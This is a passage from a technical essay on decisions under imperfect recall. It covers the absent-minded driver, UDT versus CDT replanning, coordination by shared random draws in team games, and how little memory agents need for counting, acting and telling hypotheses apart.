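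Aumann and colleagues would object to calling this a choice made at the exit, since they think the driver can coordinate his two choices only before he sets out. They recommend the same coin as a defender of UDT, but they disagree about a driver who no longer has the plan. On their view, he must treat his behaviour at the other exit as given, so he can check a plan he remembers but has no obvious way to find one he has forgotten.

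Aumann and colleagues are right that the driver can't exchange information with himself between exits, but he can still make matching choices if both come from one calculation. They accept most of what this requires, since they say that whatever reasoning holds at one exit must hold at the other and that the driver knows this. But they deny that he may use this fact to choose both actions together. Whether he may is the main question between CDT and UDT. The driver's example can't settle it, because the 2/3 coin passes both tests. Problems with more than one stable plan are more informative.

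### Two identical decisions

Suppose an agent chooses A or B twice, with its memory erased in between. Choosing A both times is worth 1, choosing B both times is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth nothing. The best plan is to choose B both times.

"Always A" nevertheless passes the one-off test, just as always pressing the green button did in the earlier example. An agent that regenerates its plan by asking whether it could improve on A will therefore confirm A every time. Taking small steps doesn't help either. If the agent chooses B with probability p each time, its expected payoff is

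(1 − p)² + 2p² = 1 − 2p + 3p².

This falls from 1 at p = 0 to a low of 2/3 at p = 1/3, then rises to 2 at p = 1. An agent that starts below 1/3 and keeps making small improvements ends up at "always A". To find the best plan, it has to compare whole plans, and comparing the two fixed plans is enough.

The same failure occurs without absentmindedness. In the tree with the forgotten chance event, the agent can plan to go on after left, stop after right, and choose L at M. Each of these actions is the best one given the other two, yet the plan averages 2.5 and the best plan averages 3. Halpern and Pass use a version of this tree to show that checking one step at a time is enough with perfect recall but not without it. Their own definition of equilibrium lets the agent consider changes at several information sets together.

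Now suppose B-B also has a payoff of 1, so that both matching pairs are equally good. Comparing whole plans then leaves a tie between "always A" and "always B", and the agent has to pick one. If it tosses a fresh coin at each decision, its choices match only half the time. A fixed rule, such as taking the option that comes first in the alphabet, makes them match every time.

The rule must refer to something that stays the same between the two decisions. "Take the button on the left" fails if someone swaps the buttons, and "take the first one that comes to mind" fails if a different one comes to mind first the second time. This agent needs the same result twice, so a pseudorandom generator that restarts from the same seed would be a good tie-breaker, although it was useless to the driver. If the two options have no names and no lasting differences, and someone shuffles them between the decisions,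 no rule can ensure that the agent picks the same one twice.

A tie between two plans also gives some support to Aumann and colleagues. An agent calculating at the moment of decision can work out that both plans are best, but not which one it follows on the other occasion. Something fixed beforehand has to determine that, even if it is only a habit of choosing the first of the best plans on a list.

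### What both calculations must share

An agent that works out its plan again at every decision will reach the original plan if it starts each time from the same description of the problem, the same goals and the same prior (the probabilities it held at the outset). It must also search equally well and break ties the same way each time.

The description has to cover the whole problem, but it need not match what the agent sees at the moment, because a plan can assign different actions to different observations. Suppose that by the second exit the driver has come to believe that the road has three exits and that he lives at the third. With the same payoffs for home and the motel, he would calculate his expected payoff as 4p² − 3p³ and continue with probability 8/9. If he continued with the correct probability of 2/3 at the first exit, he now averages 2/3 × (4 − 3 × 8/9) = 0.89 a night, which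 is less than the 1 he would get by always driving to the motel.

New information doesn't always change which plan is better. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, describe a driver who may be absent-minded at each exit, in which case he drives past without noticing it. He chooses between fixed plans to continue or leave. Planning to leave is better if 4a + b is greater than 1, where a is the probability that he misses only the first exit and b is the probability that he misses both. When he notices an exit, he learns that he isn't missing both. Leaving is now better if 4a/(1 − b) is greater than 1, which is the same condition. Noticing an exit rules out only the case in which he would have reached the motel under either plan, so he can work the plan out again with or without this information and get the same answer.

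Working the plan out again saves the driver from having to remember it, but he still needs some lasting memory of how the road works, and he can't learn the road by driving it if he forgets every journey. Under infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not describe the world completely, he can learn if he always remembers whether he got home and has a small probability ε of also remembering the exits. His problem is then equivalent to one in which, on most nights, a perfect predictor makes both choices by working out what the driver would do if he were making them. On a few nights, the driver makes one of the choices himself and the predictor makes the other. In the long run he learns the best updateless policy, but the learning time grows in proportion to 1/ε, so he needs about ten times as long when ε is one in a thousand as when it is one in a hundred.

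A change of goals is harder to call an error. Suppose the driver has grown so tired by the second exit that he now values the motel at 2. He recomputes, finds that he should always continue, and drives on. He averages only 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 a night by the payoffs he had in the bar, but he has followed the plan he now considers best. If he wants to keep to the old plan, he must remember his old values or be able to work them out, for instance by reasoning that he always values the motel more after midnight.

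Two calculations can also start from the same facts and goals but use different criteria. In their second model, Milano and Perea give the driver beliefs about both his final destination and the time. When he sees an exit, he rules out having already left the road, and they conclude that he should continue with probability 0.53. A driver who planned with the 2/3 coin and works the plan out again by their method will make the same choice at both exits, but not the one he planned in the bar. Milano and Perea argue that only their answer protects him from a guaranteed loss, but it earns him less per night than the 2/3 coin.

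The prior causes trouble when an agent thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to it. *Open-minded updatelessness* illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each swerve or dare, and both do badly if both dare. Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her policy perfectly. If she plans to dare whatever happens, an ordinary opponent will swerve. Then she sees the opponent dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents might dare regardless of what she does. If she recomputes her plan with a prior that gives such opponents enough weight, she swerves.

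An ordinary opponent who foresees this can dare on purpose, so recomputing leaves Alice open to exploitation. If she refused to revise her prior, she would crash into opponents who really do always dare. Under *open-minded updatelessness*, she should revise it and follow the plan she now thinks she ought to have made at the start. In the discussion after the post, a reader objects that opponents will then compete to put ideas into her head. The reply is that she would have wanted these ideas from the beginning.

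Alice can choose between the two policies because she remembers which thought was new. An agent whose memory has been erased may know that some opponents always dare, but not whether it considered them when it first planned. If so, it can't work out what it didn't know then.

An updateless agent might instead choose how much of its knowledge to set aside. Its plan will depend on facts it learned along the way if it sets aside too little, but if it sets aside too much, it can't compute the best plan or even write one down. A driver could plan as he would have in the bar, but he could hardly plan as someone who has never heard of roads. His goals might not survive either, since someone who doesn't know what a home is can't want to get there. Choosing what to set aside therefore means choosing which less informed agent's plan to follow, and a forgetful agent has to make the same choice at every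 decision.

Unequal effort can also make the two answers differ. In the first problem with A and B, suppose the agent starts each search at a random value of p and improves it in small steps. It ends at A one time in three and at B two times in three. The two searches disagree 4/9 of the time, and the average payoff is 1. If the agent starts each search from five random values and keeps the best result, the average rises to about 1.98. Using the same list of starting values on both occasions guarantees that the answers match, though both could still be A.

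Precision matters for the same reason. If B-B is worth 1.001 and A-A is worth 1, an agent that calculates to three decimal places chooses B. If it rounds to two decimal places on the other occasion, it finds a tie and chooses A because A comes first alphabetically.

Unequal effort can sometimes help. Suppose the driver is alert at the first exit and computes 2/3, but at the second he is tired and compares only 0, 1/2 and 1. He then picks 1/2, and his average is 2/3 × (4 − 3/2) = 1.67, better than the best plan he could make in the bar. He does better because his tiredness makes him more likely to leave at the second exit than at the first, even though he can't tell them apart. If he is tired first and alert later, he averages only 1.

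Ties can stop an agent from attempting a good plan. Halpern and Pass change the tree with the forgotten chance event so that after right, L yields −6 and R yields 3, which makes the two sides mirror images. Two plans now tie for best, with an average of 2.5. The agent can go on after left, stop after right and choose L at M, or it can stop after left, go on after right and choose R. But an agent that has seen left and can't count on remembering its strategy doesn't know whether it will choose L or R at M. If it thinks the two equally likely, going on averages −1.5, so Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop on both sides and get 2. A lasting habit of breaking ties in favour of L would raise this agent's average by 0.5.

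## Two partners who cannot talk: plans that need one shared random draw

Two partners who share a goal but can't talk have much the same problem as one person who forgets between decisions. In bridge, North and South play as a team, but neither sees the other's cards. Battigalli (1997) points out in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated such a pair as a single forgetful player in their 1944 book on game theory. This player knows North's hand when it chooses a card for North, but has forgotten that hand when it then sees South's and chooses a card for South. The signalling conventions the partners agree on beforehand are part of its plan. Isbell's organisation, whose people act on instructions from head office, is a larger player of the same kind.

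Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, show how to turn a team into a single forgetful player and a forgetful player into a team. The first conversion erases the members' names from the decision tree and lets one coordinator make all their choices. The second gives each information set to a different person and splits the payoff equally. Separate random choices by the members correspond to fresh randomisation by the coordinator, while one joint random choice before the game corresponds to a single draw.

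Carminati and colleagues assume that every player knows how many moves have taken place, which excludes the absent-minded driver. The agents in this section always know which decision they face, but not what they saw or did earlier. By Isbell's theorem, such an agent gains nothing by randomizing when it acts alone, but it may need to randomize against an opponent.

### Matching each other without being predictable

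Suppose Nina and Tom sit in separate rooms and each write down heads or tails. Olga, who can't see what they write, guesses heads or tails. Nina and Tom win 1 if their choices match and Olga's guess is different, and otherwise they win nothing. Olga wants to stop them, and she knows their method but not the result of any coin they toss in secret.

If Nina and Tom follow a fixed plan, they always lose. If they both plan to write heads, Olga guesses heads. If they plan to write different things, they lose no matter what she guesses.

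They do much better if they toss a fair coin before they part and both write down the result. They then always match, and Olga guesses wrong half the time, so they win with probability 1/2. No method can guarantee them more, because Olga can guess by tossing her own fair coin, and she will then be right half the time whenever they match.

If they can't share a coin, each has to randomise separately. Let Nina write heads with probability a and Tom with probability b. If Olga guesses tails, they win with probability ab. If she guesses heads, they win with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The product of these two probabilities is

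ab × (1 − a)(1 − b) = a(1 − a) × b(1 − b) ≤ 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16,

because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. If both probabilities were above 1/4, their product would be above 1/16. At least one of them is therefore 1/4 or less, and Olga can choose the guess that produces it. Two separate fair coins give Nina and Tom exactly 1/4, so this is the most they can guarantee. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, proves the same limit in another way, for a version in which the team wins if all three players' pennies match.

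The argument also applies to larger teams. If n partners all have to match, separate coins guarantee them at most a 1/2ⁿ chance of success, while a shared coin still guarantees 1/2. For ten partners, 1/2ⁿ is one chance in 1,024.

| Method | Driver's best expected payoff | Nina and Tom's best guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 1 | 0 |
| Single draw at the outset | 1 | 1/2 |
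| Fresh draw at each decision | 4/3 | 1/4 |

A single draw makes the two decisions agree, which was no use to the driver but is exactly what Nina and Tom need.

Someone who plays both parts alone has to remember the toss. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) describe a forgetful player called Bob, who submits a move in advance and has to confirm it on the day of the game. If his two moves differ, he forfeits. To let Bob use a single draw, they add a variable for the result, which he can observe at both decisions. They note that this can change the specification of the game. Tewolde and colleagues leave single draws out of their analysis because such draws "would imply a form of memory". This is a good objection in Bob's case, since remembering the toss would tell him which move he submitted, and he is supposed to have forgotten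 that. It has less force for Nina and Tom, who have ordinary memories and could easily have met beforehand.

The shared coin doesn't have to work perfectly. If Tom misremembers the result with probability e, the pair wins with probability (1 − e)/2, which is better than separate coins as long as e is below 1/2. The same formula applies if Tom's memory is perfect but Olga finds out the result with probability e.

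Without a shared coin, the two sides have no stable way to play. Nina and Tom could win at least half the time by both writing down whichever side Olga guesses less often, so in any stable arrangement they must already win at least that often. But if they draw separately, Olga can always hold their chance of winning to 1/4 or less, so she would want to change her guess. Tewolde and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a footballer who chooses a side for her penalty before the whistle and again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. If both she and the goalkeeper randomise evenly at every decision, she would rather pick one side and keep to it, but then the goalkeeper would jump that way.

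### A plan that anyone can work out

A forgetful agent with two equally good plans can coordinate its decisions by always taking the one that comes first in the alphabet. Nina and Tom could use this rule without having met, and both would write heads. But Olga can apply the same rule, so she would guess heads and they would never win. A more complicated rule, such as writing heads on odd dates, has the same weakness if Olga can work out that they use it. If Nina and Tom can each work out a plan from public facts alone, Olga can too.

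Farina observes that partners who can't communicate before a game could still make a shared draw by seeding a random number generator from a common clock. This protects them only if Olga can't see the clock or doesn't know the formula. Otherwise she can compute the same draw.

They can solve this by combining the time with a secret number they agreed on earlier. Many login codes work this way. A phone and a server each compute the same short-lived code from the time and a secret they both store. Nina and Tom could use one secret for many games without keeping any record of them. But they do have to store the secret, so a forgetful agent facing a well-informed opponent can't rely entirely on working out its plan again.

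If the agent keeps no secret, it can still work out at each decision that it should toss a fair coin. Olga can work this out too, but she can't predict how the coins will land, so the plan still wins a quarter of the time.

### A shared coin as a code

A shared draw can also let one partner inform the other without informing the opponent. In a game from Carminati and colleagues, only Nina sees the result of a fair coin flip. She then announces "heads" or "tails" to everyone, truthfully or not. Tom and Olga each guess the result, and Nina and Tom win only if Tom is right and Olga is wrong.

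Without a shared coin, Olga learns as much from the announcement as Tom does. Suppose that after hearing it, they both give heads a probability of q, and Tom guesses heads with probability x. The partners win with probability qx if Olga guesses tails and (1 − q)(1 − x) if she guesses heads. Tom's best choice is x = 1 − q, which makes these equal. The partners then win with probability q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1/2. Nina therefore can't improve on an uninformative announcement, with which the partners win a quarter of the time.

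Suppose Nina and Tom secretly toss a coin beforehand. If it lands heads, she tells the truth and he believes her. If it lands tails, she lies and he guesses the opposite of what she says. Tom is always right, while Olga learns nothing and is wrong half the time. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the shared coin raises the partners' expected payoff from −1/2 to 0.

The result of the coin flip contains no information about what Nina saw, but Tom needs it to understand her announcement. A stored random result can therefore be valuable even if it records nothing that has happened in the game.

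### A report lost before the second decision

Forgetting can also make an agent with no opponent want to change its plan, as in the previous section's tree with the forgotten chance event. That tree comes from Piccione and Rubinstein. Battigalli uses a modified version that lets the agent take a safe payoff of 3 before the chance event.

```
take 3
enter → left  → exit → 2
                down → (M) L → 5
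                           R → 0
        right → exit → 2
                down → (M) L → 0
                           R → 6
```

Left and right are equally likely, and by M the agent has forgotten which one it saw. The best plan is to enter, exit after left, go down after right, and choose R at M, which gives an average of 4.

If the agent enters and sees left, the plan gives it 2, but going down and then choosing L would give it 5. Piccione and Rubinstein's test for time consistency lets the agent compare whole plans for the rest of the problem, so they say that the best plan is not time consistent.

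Battigalli finds this conclusion hard to make sense of. The agent at M can't see that it has departed from the plan, and he thinks it would naturally assume that it hadn't, since that seems to be part of having a plan. It would therefore infer that the chance event was right, choose R and get 0. To get the 5, it would need some way to change its own later beliefs. Battigalli says a model should include any such ability explicitly, which would make it a different decision problem.

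He finds the point even more compelling for a team. Suppose Nina sees the chance event and makes every choice except the one at M, which is Tom's. If she sees left and goes down, she can't tell Tom that she has changed the plan. Tom takes her going down as a sign that she saw right, so he chooses R.

Battigalli proposes a weaker test, constrained time consistency. When an agent reconsiders its plan at an information set, it may change its present action and what it would do at information sets that the original plan never reaches, because the agent would know there that it had departed from the plan. It must expect to follow the original plan at every other information set. A plan is constrained time consistent if no such change raises the agent's expected payoff at any information set the plan can reach.

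The best plan in his tree passes this test. After left, the agent may consider going down, but it must expect to choose R at M, because the original plan also leads to M. Going down would then give it 0, so it exits for 2.

The plan to take 3 at the outset fails Battigalli's test. Because it never reaches the later information sets, the agent may revise its choices at all of them together and switch to the plan worth 4. The original plan can still pass the one-off test. If it says to exit after both left and right, entering seems to be worth only 2, so changing just the first action gains nothing. Battigalli's test allows the agent to expect that its later self, finding that it has entered, will realise that a better plan has replaced the old one. He thinks this expectation is more plausible when one person makes both decisions than when two people do.

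He proves three results:

- Every ex ante optimal plan is constrained time consistent.
- A plan is constrained time consistent exactly when it passes the one-off test whatever instructions one adds for the information sets it never reaches.
- For every constrained time consistent plan, there are instructions for the unreached sets under which it also passes a stricter test. This requires the agent to have no reason to change a single action anywhere, even at the unreached sets, and to hold suitable beliefs there.

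Battigalli's test agrees with the ordinary one when recall is perfect, so only optimal plans pass, but worse plans can also pass when recall is imperfect. One is the inferior plan from the previous section: enter, go down after left, exit after right and choose L at M. It passes even though it averages 3.5 rather than 4, because the choices that would have to change together are all on the plan's own path. The driver reaches his only information set whatever he plans, so for him Battigalli's test is the same as the one-off test, and he may keep his 2/3 coin.

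The analysis assumes that the agent still remembers its original plan at M. Battigalli says that without this assumption, another approach would be more appropriate.

### Orders without information

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that Battigalli's test suits a team whose members can't pass on what they know, but reply that such a team may still be able to pass on orders. For example, an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery commander but still able to send a message about whether to open fire. Similarly, someone may read a situation report too long to memorise and remember only its conclusion about what to do later.

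If Nina could send Tom an order in Battigalli's tree, she would always go down and tell him to play L after left and R after right. They would then average 5.5, which is 1.5 more than they can average without a message.

The reply shows that a player who can't pass on information can sometimes still pass on a decision. But Battigalli can answer that Tom then acts on something missing from the original tree. Once he has the order, he knows whether he is on the left or the right side of M, so the two points no longer belong in one information set. In this small example, he can also work out everything Nina saw from the order.

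An order to fire or hold fire takes only one bit, even when the enemy might be in any of a thousand positions. An artillery officer can therefore carry out the best plan while knowing very little about the situation. Likewise, an agent that can remember only one bit may do better to store a decision than a fact, provided that it can work out the decision before it loses the facts.

### How to compute a team plan

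Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, began the study of teams like Nina and Tom's, whose members share a goal and face an opponent. A team-maxmin equilibrium is the set of separate random choices that guarantees the team the most. As Carminati and colleagues report, von Stengel and Koller showed that against a single opponent, it is also the equilibrium between individual players that is best for the team. This fits the game with Nina, Tom and Olga, where none of the three can gain by changing only their own choice if all toss fair coins. Nina and Tom can gain only by changing together. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, extends the proof that such equilibria exist to a wider class of games, including some where players choose from a continuous range.

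*Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) studies limits on how inefficient such an equilibrium can be compared with other solutions. It suggests security as an application, where one agent may control several resources that can't communicate. In the example with n partners, a shared coin makes the team 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to win as separate draws do, and this ratio grows without limit as the team grows.

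Farina compares teams that can never communicate, teams that can coordinate only before play, and teams that can talk privately throughout. More communication increases what a team can win and tends to make the best plan easier to compute, even though it then has more options.

When Nina and Tom draw separately, the formula for their chance of winning contains products such as ab, so a computer may settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. For a shared draw, Farina imagines the partners writing complete joint plans on slips of paper, sealing them in envelopes and picking one at random. Their expected payoff is then an average over the envelopes, so linear programming, a standard method, can find the best probabilities.

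The difficulty is the number of possible envelopes. A team with 20 information sets and two actions at each has 2²⁰ fixed plans, more than a million. Many programs therefore start with only a few plans. They find the best way to randomise among these, look for a joint plan that would do better against the opponent's current reply, add it to the list and repeat. In Nina and Tom's game, a program might start with "both heads". Olga replies with heads, so the program adds "both tails". It then finds that picking each plan half the time guarantees 1/2, and that no further plan helps. In larger games, finding the next plan can itself be hard.

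Carminati and colleagues take another approach, which turns the forgetful player into one with perfect recall. They illustrate it with two poker players who secretly work together against a third. An imaginary coordinator sees the bets but nobody's cards. Before each partner acts, the coordinator says what to do with every card the partner might hold, such as "bet with a king, fold with anything else". The partner follows the instruction for the card they hold. If the partner then bets, the coordinator can infer that the card is a king. The coordinator never forgets anything it learns, so programs designed for players with perfect recall can compute its plan.

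The partners randomly draw the coordinator's complete plan together before the game, so the coordinator doesn't have to be present during play. Each partner then uses the public bets to work out what the coordinator would say. They stay coordinated because they share the same secret draw and see the same bets.

The amount of computation the method needs depends on how much the partners know that they don't have in common. Carminati and colleagues measure this with a number k, which is 1 if all the partners have the same information. With two actions at each decision, the size of their representation is at most roughly proportional to the number of points in the original tree times 3ᵏ⁺¹, which is 9 when k is 1 and 177,147 when k is 10. Their tests show large gains in speed when k is small. They also prove that if both sides are forgetful, finding the best plan with separate draws belongs to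 a complexity class that computer scientists believe is harder than the one for shared draws.

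## Agents with a few bits of memory, and notes that may be false

The absent-minded driver can get home reliably by using a coin on the dashboard. He places it heads up before he sets out. At each exit, he turns the coin over and continues if it shows heads, and leaves if it shows tails. He therefore passes the first exit and takes the second, for a payoff of 4 every night, while the best plan without the coin averages 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein ruled out such aids in order to study forgetting by itself. Allowing them raises the new questions of how much memory a task needs and what happens if the memory is wrong.

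Aumann and colleagues point out that a coin helps even if it starts on a random side. Half the time the driver finds tails at the first exit and leaves for a payoff of 0, and half the time he gets home for a payoff of 4, so he averages 2. He can raise his average slightly, to about 2.04, by continuing with probability 1/6 when he sees tails and leaving the coin as it is, since he can't tell whether he turned it over himself.

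The driver needs more coins on a longer road. To leave at the seventeenth exit by a fixed rule, he must find a different arrangement of coins at each of the 17 exits. If an arrangement came up twice, he would repeat the same cycle and never leave. Four coins have only 16 arrangements, so he needs five. In general, according to the computer scientist Flajolet, a counter running from 1 to M needs essentially log₂ M bits.

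With fewer than five coins, no fixed rule works, but the driver can randomise. He puts the m possible arrangements of the coins in order. At each exit, with probability m/17, he changes the coins to the next arrangement, or leaves the road if they are already in the last one.

| Coins | Arrangements used | Chance of leaving at exit 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.2% |
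| 3 | 8 | 9.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 35.7% |
| 5 | 17 | 100% |

### Counting approximately

The driver needs an exact count because leaving at exit 16 is no better than leaving at exit 1. For many tasks, an approximate count is good enough. *Counting Large Numbers of Events in Small Registers* (Morris, 1978) describes a program that had to count many kinds of events on a machine with room for only eight bits per counter. Eight bits can't hold an exact count above 255, and some of the events occurred far more times than that.

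One remedy is to toss a coin at each event and count only the heads. After 400 events the register holds about 200, and doubling it gives an estimate within 40 of the true count 95% of the time. But after a single event the estimate is either 0 or 2, an error of 100%.

Morris stored something close to the logarithm of the count instead. In a simple version, the register value v stands for 2ᵛ − 1 events, and each new event raises v by one with probability 1/2ᵛ. The first event always raises v, the second raises it half the time, and later increases become rarer. An increase adds 2ᵛ to the estimate and happens with probability 1/2ᵛ, so each event adds exactly 1 on average. The program needs only the current value of v to continue.

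This version is crude, so Morris spaced the values more closely. He let v stand for 30 × ((31/30)ᵛ − 1) events and raised v by one with probability (30/31)ᵛ. Eight bits can then count about 130,000 events, with an error of at most 24% in 95% of cases. An exact counter would need 17 bits to count that many.

Nelson and Yu (2020), in *Optimal Bounds for Approximate Counting*, show that the memory needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the count. Counting to a trillion instead of a million doubles the length of an exact counter from 20 bits to 40 but hardly lengthens an approximate one. They also prove that no method can achieve the same accuracy with less than about a third of the memory theirs uses. According to *On the amortized complexity of approximate counting* (2022), the data store Redis uses a variant of Morris's counter to track how often users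 request each item in its cache.

Approximate counting wouldn't help the driver much. By Morris's formula for the error, the closely spaced version is typically off by about two exits at exit 17 and saves him only one coin. The crude version saves two coins but is typically off by about 12 exits.

### Acting only on present sensations

Some agents keep no record and act only on what they sense now. Computer scientists study them with a model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in one of several states. An action brings a payoff and moves the world to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The agent doesn't see the state, only an observation that may be the same in several states. It tries to maximise its total payoff, usually giving less weight to later payoffs.

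A memoryless policy assigns each observation an action, or a probability for each action. In a decision tree of the process, all the moments with the same observation would form one information set for this agent. A robot that gets the same reading a thousand times is therefore absent-minded in the same sense as the driver.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example in which an agent without memory does better by choosing at random than by always choosing the same action. Two states look alike to the agent, and action A is right in one while action B is right in the other. The right action earns a reward of R and switches the state, while the wrong one loses R and leaves the state unchanged. An agent that always chooses A gets R at most once, then loses R at every step. An agent that tosses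 a fair coin at each step averages 0.

If R is 1 and each payoff counts for 90% as much as the one before it, the totals are as follows.

| Policy | Starting in the better state | Starting in the worse state |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and acts on it | 10 | 10 |
| Alternates A and B | 10 | 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the same action | −8 | −10 |

All these gaps grow without limit as R increases. Random choice is therefore much better than a fixed rule here, but still much worse than seeing the state. Alternating between actions does nearly as well as seeing the state. Singh and colleagues don't count alternating as memoryless, because the agent has to know whether it is at an odd or an even step. A single bit recording the last action would be enough memory to alternate.

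They also prove that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every observation. In another example, the agent has a real choice at only one observation. Making action A more likely there helps an agent starting from a second observation and hurts one starting from a third. "The best policy" is therefore undefined until someone decides how much weight to give each starting point, as the driver does when he plans from the bar.

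Finding the best memoryless policy can also be very hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Michael Littman proved the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Trying every fixed policy soon becomes impractical, because a robot with four actions has about a million fixed policies if there are 10 possible observations and about a trillion if there are 20.

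Kaelbling (1996) adds that even the best mapping from observations to actions may perform very badly. In the paper's example, a robot looking for a printer takes an infinite number of steps on average under every fixed rule. This could happen if the printer were halfway along a corridor with identical offices at both ends. A robot that always goes left would never leave the left-hand office, while one that tosses a coin would need two attempts on average from either end.

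These are worst cases, and *Learning Policies with External Memory* says that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems. A designer can often avoid the difficulty by making similar places look different, for example by painting the two offices different colours.

### Adding a few internal states

The most thorough way to handle hidden states is to keep a probability for each one and update it after every observation. Williams and Singh call such methods "notoriously expensive" in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. Even when the world has only a few states, the probabilities can take infinitely many values.

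A finite-state controller has a fixed number of internal states and a rule that determines its action and next internal state from its current internal state and observation. The rule may choose either at random. The driver with his coin is a controller with two internal states, heads and tails. The agent that alternates between A and B is also a two-state controller.

*My Brain is Full* (2013) points out that a policy with k memory states is a memoryless policy for a larger problem, in which each state of the world is paired with each state of the memory. With the coin, for instance, the driver's two exits become four situations, because the coin can show heads or tails at each exit. He sees which way up the coin is but not which exit he has reached, and his action includes whether to turn the coin over. The mathematics is the same whether the memory is in his head or on the dashboard. The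 proofs about how hard it is to find good memoryless policies therefore apply to agents with small memories too.

A larger memory makes the search much longer. If the robot with 10 observations and four actions gets one bit of memory, the number of fixed rules rises from about a million to about 10¹⁸, because it must pick one of eight combinations of action and new bit for each of 20 combinations of observation and current bit. In *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) look for the best controller of a given size, partly because the best policy of any size may be infinitely large. They find that this restricted problem is still intractable in general, but further limits on the problem or the policy can make it much easier.

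### Telling two hypotheses apart

In the examples with the exits and the alternating states, the agent needs to remember where it is. An agent may instead need to remember evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which one. It can watch as many tosses as it likes. If it kept a full tally, it would eventually be almost certain of the answer, but it can't do that with only m memory states.

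Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest long-run probability of error, P\*, that such an agent can approach. Let π₀ and π₁ be the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses. For each possible observation, divide its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and let γ be the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. Then

P\* = [2√(π₀π₁γᵐ⁻¹) − 1] ÷ (γᵐ⁻¹ − 1),

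provided that γᵐ⁻¹ is at least as large as π₀/π₁ and π₁/π₀. If this condition fails, the priors are so uneven that m states of memory can't outweigh them.

When the hypotheses start out equally likely, the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)). For the biased coin, the two ratios are 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6, so γ is 2.25 and P\* is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5ᵐ⁻¹).

| Bits | Memory states | Lowest long-run error |
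|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 22.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.2% |

With one bit, the agent can do no better than to remember the last toss.

An example with four memory states in a row shows why good rules randomise. The agent moves one step right on heads and one step left on tails, staying put if it is already at the end. It guesses that the coin favours heads when it is in the right half. This fixed rule is wrong 30.8% of the time in the long run. Its weakness is that two unlucky tosses can move the agent from the correct end to the wrong half.

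The ends can be made harder to leave, so that when a toss would take the agent away from an end, it moves only with probability δ. With δ at 0.1 the error falls to 24.2%, and with δ at 0.01 it falls to 23.0%, close to the limit of 22.9%. The agent spends nearly all its time at the ends, and it leaves the wrong end more readily than the right one. An agent following a fixed rule could imitate this by waiting for many contrary tosses before moving, but it would have to count them, and it has no memory to spare.

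Reducing δ always helps a little, but setting it to 0 traps the agent at whichever end it reaches first. An agent that starts in one of the two middle states at random is then wrong 36.8% of the time. This is why Hellman and Cover say that in general no best rule exists, only rules that come as close to the limit as one likes. Such rules are also slow to correct a mistake. With δ at 0.01, an agent at the wrong end needs about 350 tosses on average to reach the right one.

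Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, show that randomization can save an unlimited amount of memory. However many states a fixed rule has, there are problems in which it does hardly better than guessing while a random rule with two states is almost always right. For example, suppose an agent with one bit of memory must tell whether a lamp flickers once in a thousand checks or once in a million. It can set the bit at every flicker and clear it at each quiet check with a probability of about 1 in 32,000. The bit then indicates the correct rate about 97% of the time. If a fixed rule always clears the bit at the next quiet check, the bit is almost always clear at either rate, and if the rule never clears it, the bit ends up set at either rate.

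But in any particular problem, more memory can make up for the missing randomness. With 12 bits, a fixed rule could start a countdown of 4,095 checks at each flicker and report the higher rate while the countdown was running. It would be wrong only about 1% of the time. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) proves more generally that for every problem there is a number b such that a fixed rule with b extra bits always beats the best random rule. This number depends on the problem but not on how much memory the random rule has, so randomising matters most to agents with very little memory.

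In these problems, the agent's actions don't affect the evidence it receives. Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, also solve a version in which the agent picks one of two experiments each time, so it must use its small memory to choose the next experiment as well as to reach a conclusion.

An agent that follows a good rule for a small memory can look prejudiced. Suppose two agents use the four-state rule with δ at 0.01, and one starts at the left end and the other at the right. They can watch the same hundred tosses and still disagree, although neither has misapplied the rule. The order of the evidence also matters. If an agent starts in the middle, four heads followed by two tails will usually leave it at the right end, while the reverse order will often leave it stuck at the left. The agent may also ignore weak evidence, since the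 formula contains only the most informative observation on each side. The economist Andrea Wilson showed in 2014 that the best use of a limited memory can account for several known biases, including confirmation bias.

### Learning what to do without remembering the journey

In the cases so far, somebody has worked out the agent's rule in advance. An agent that forgets each separate journey might instead learn a rule by trial and error, keeping a running average of the payoff that follows each action. These averages are a kind of memory, but they don't show the agent where it is now.

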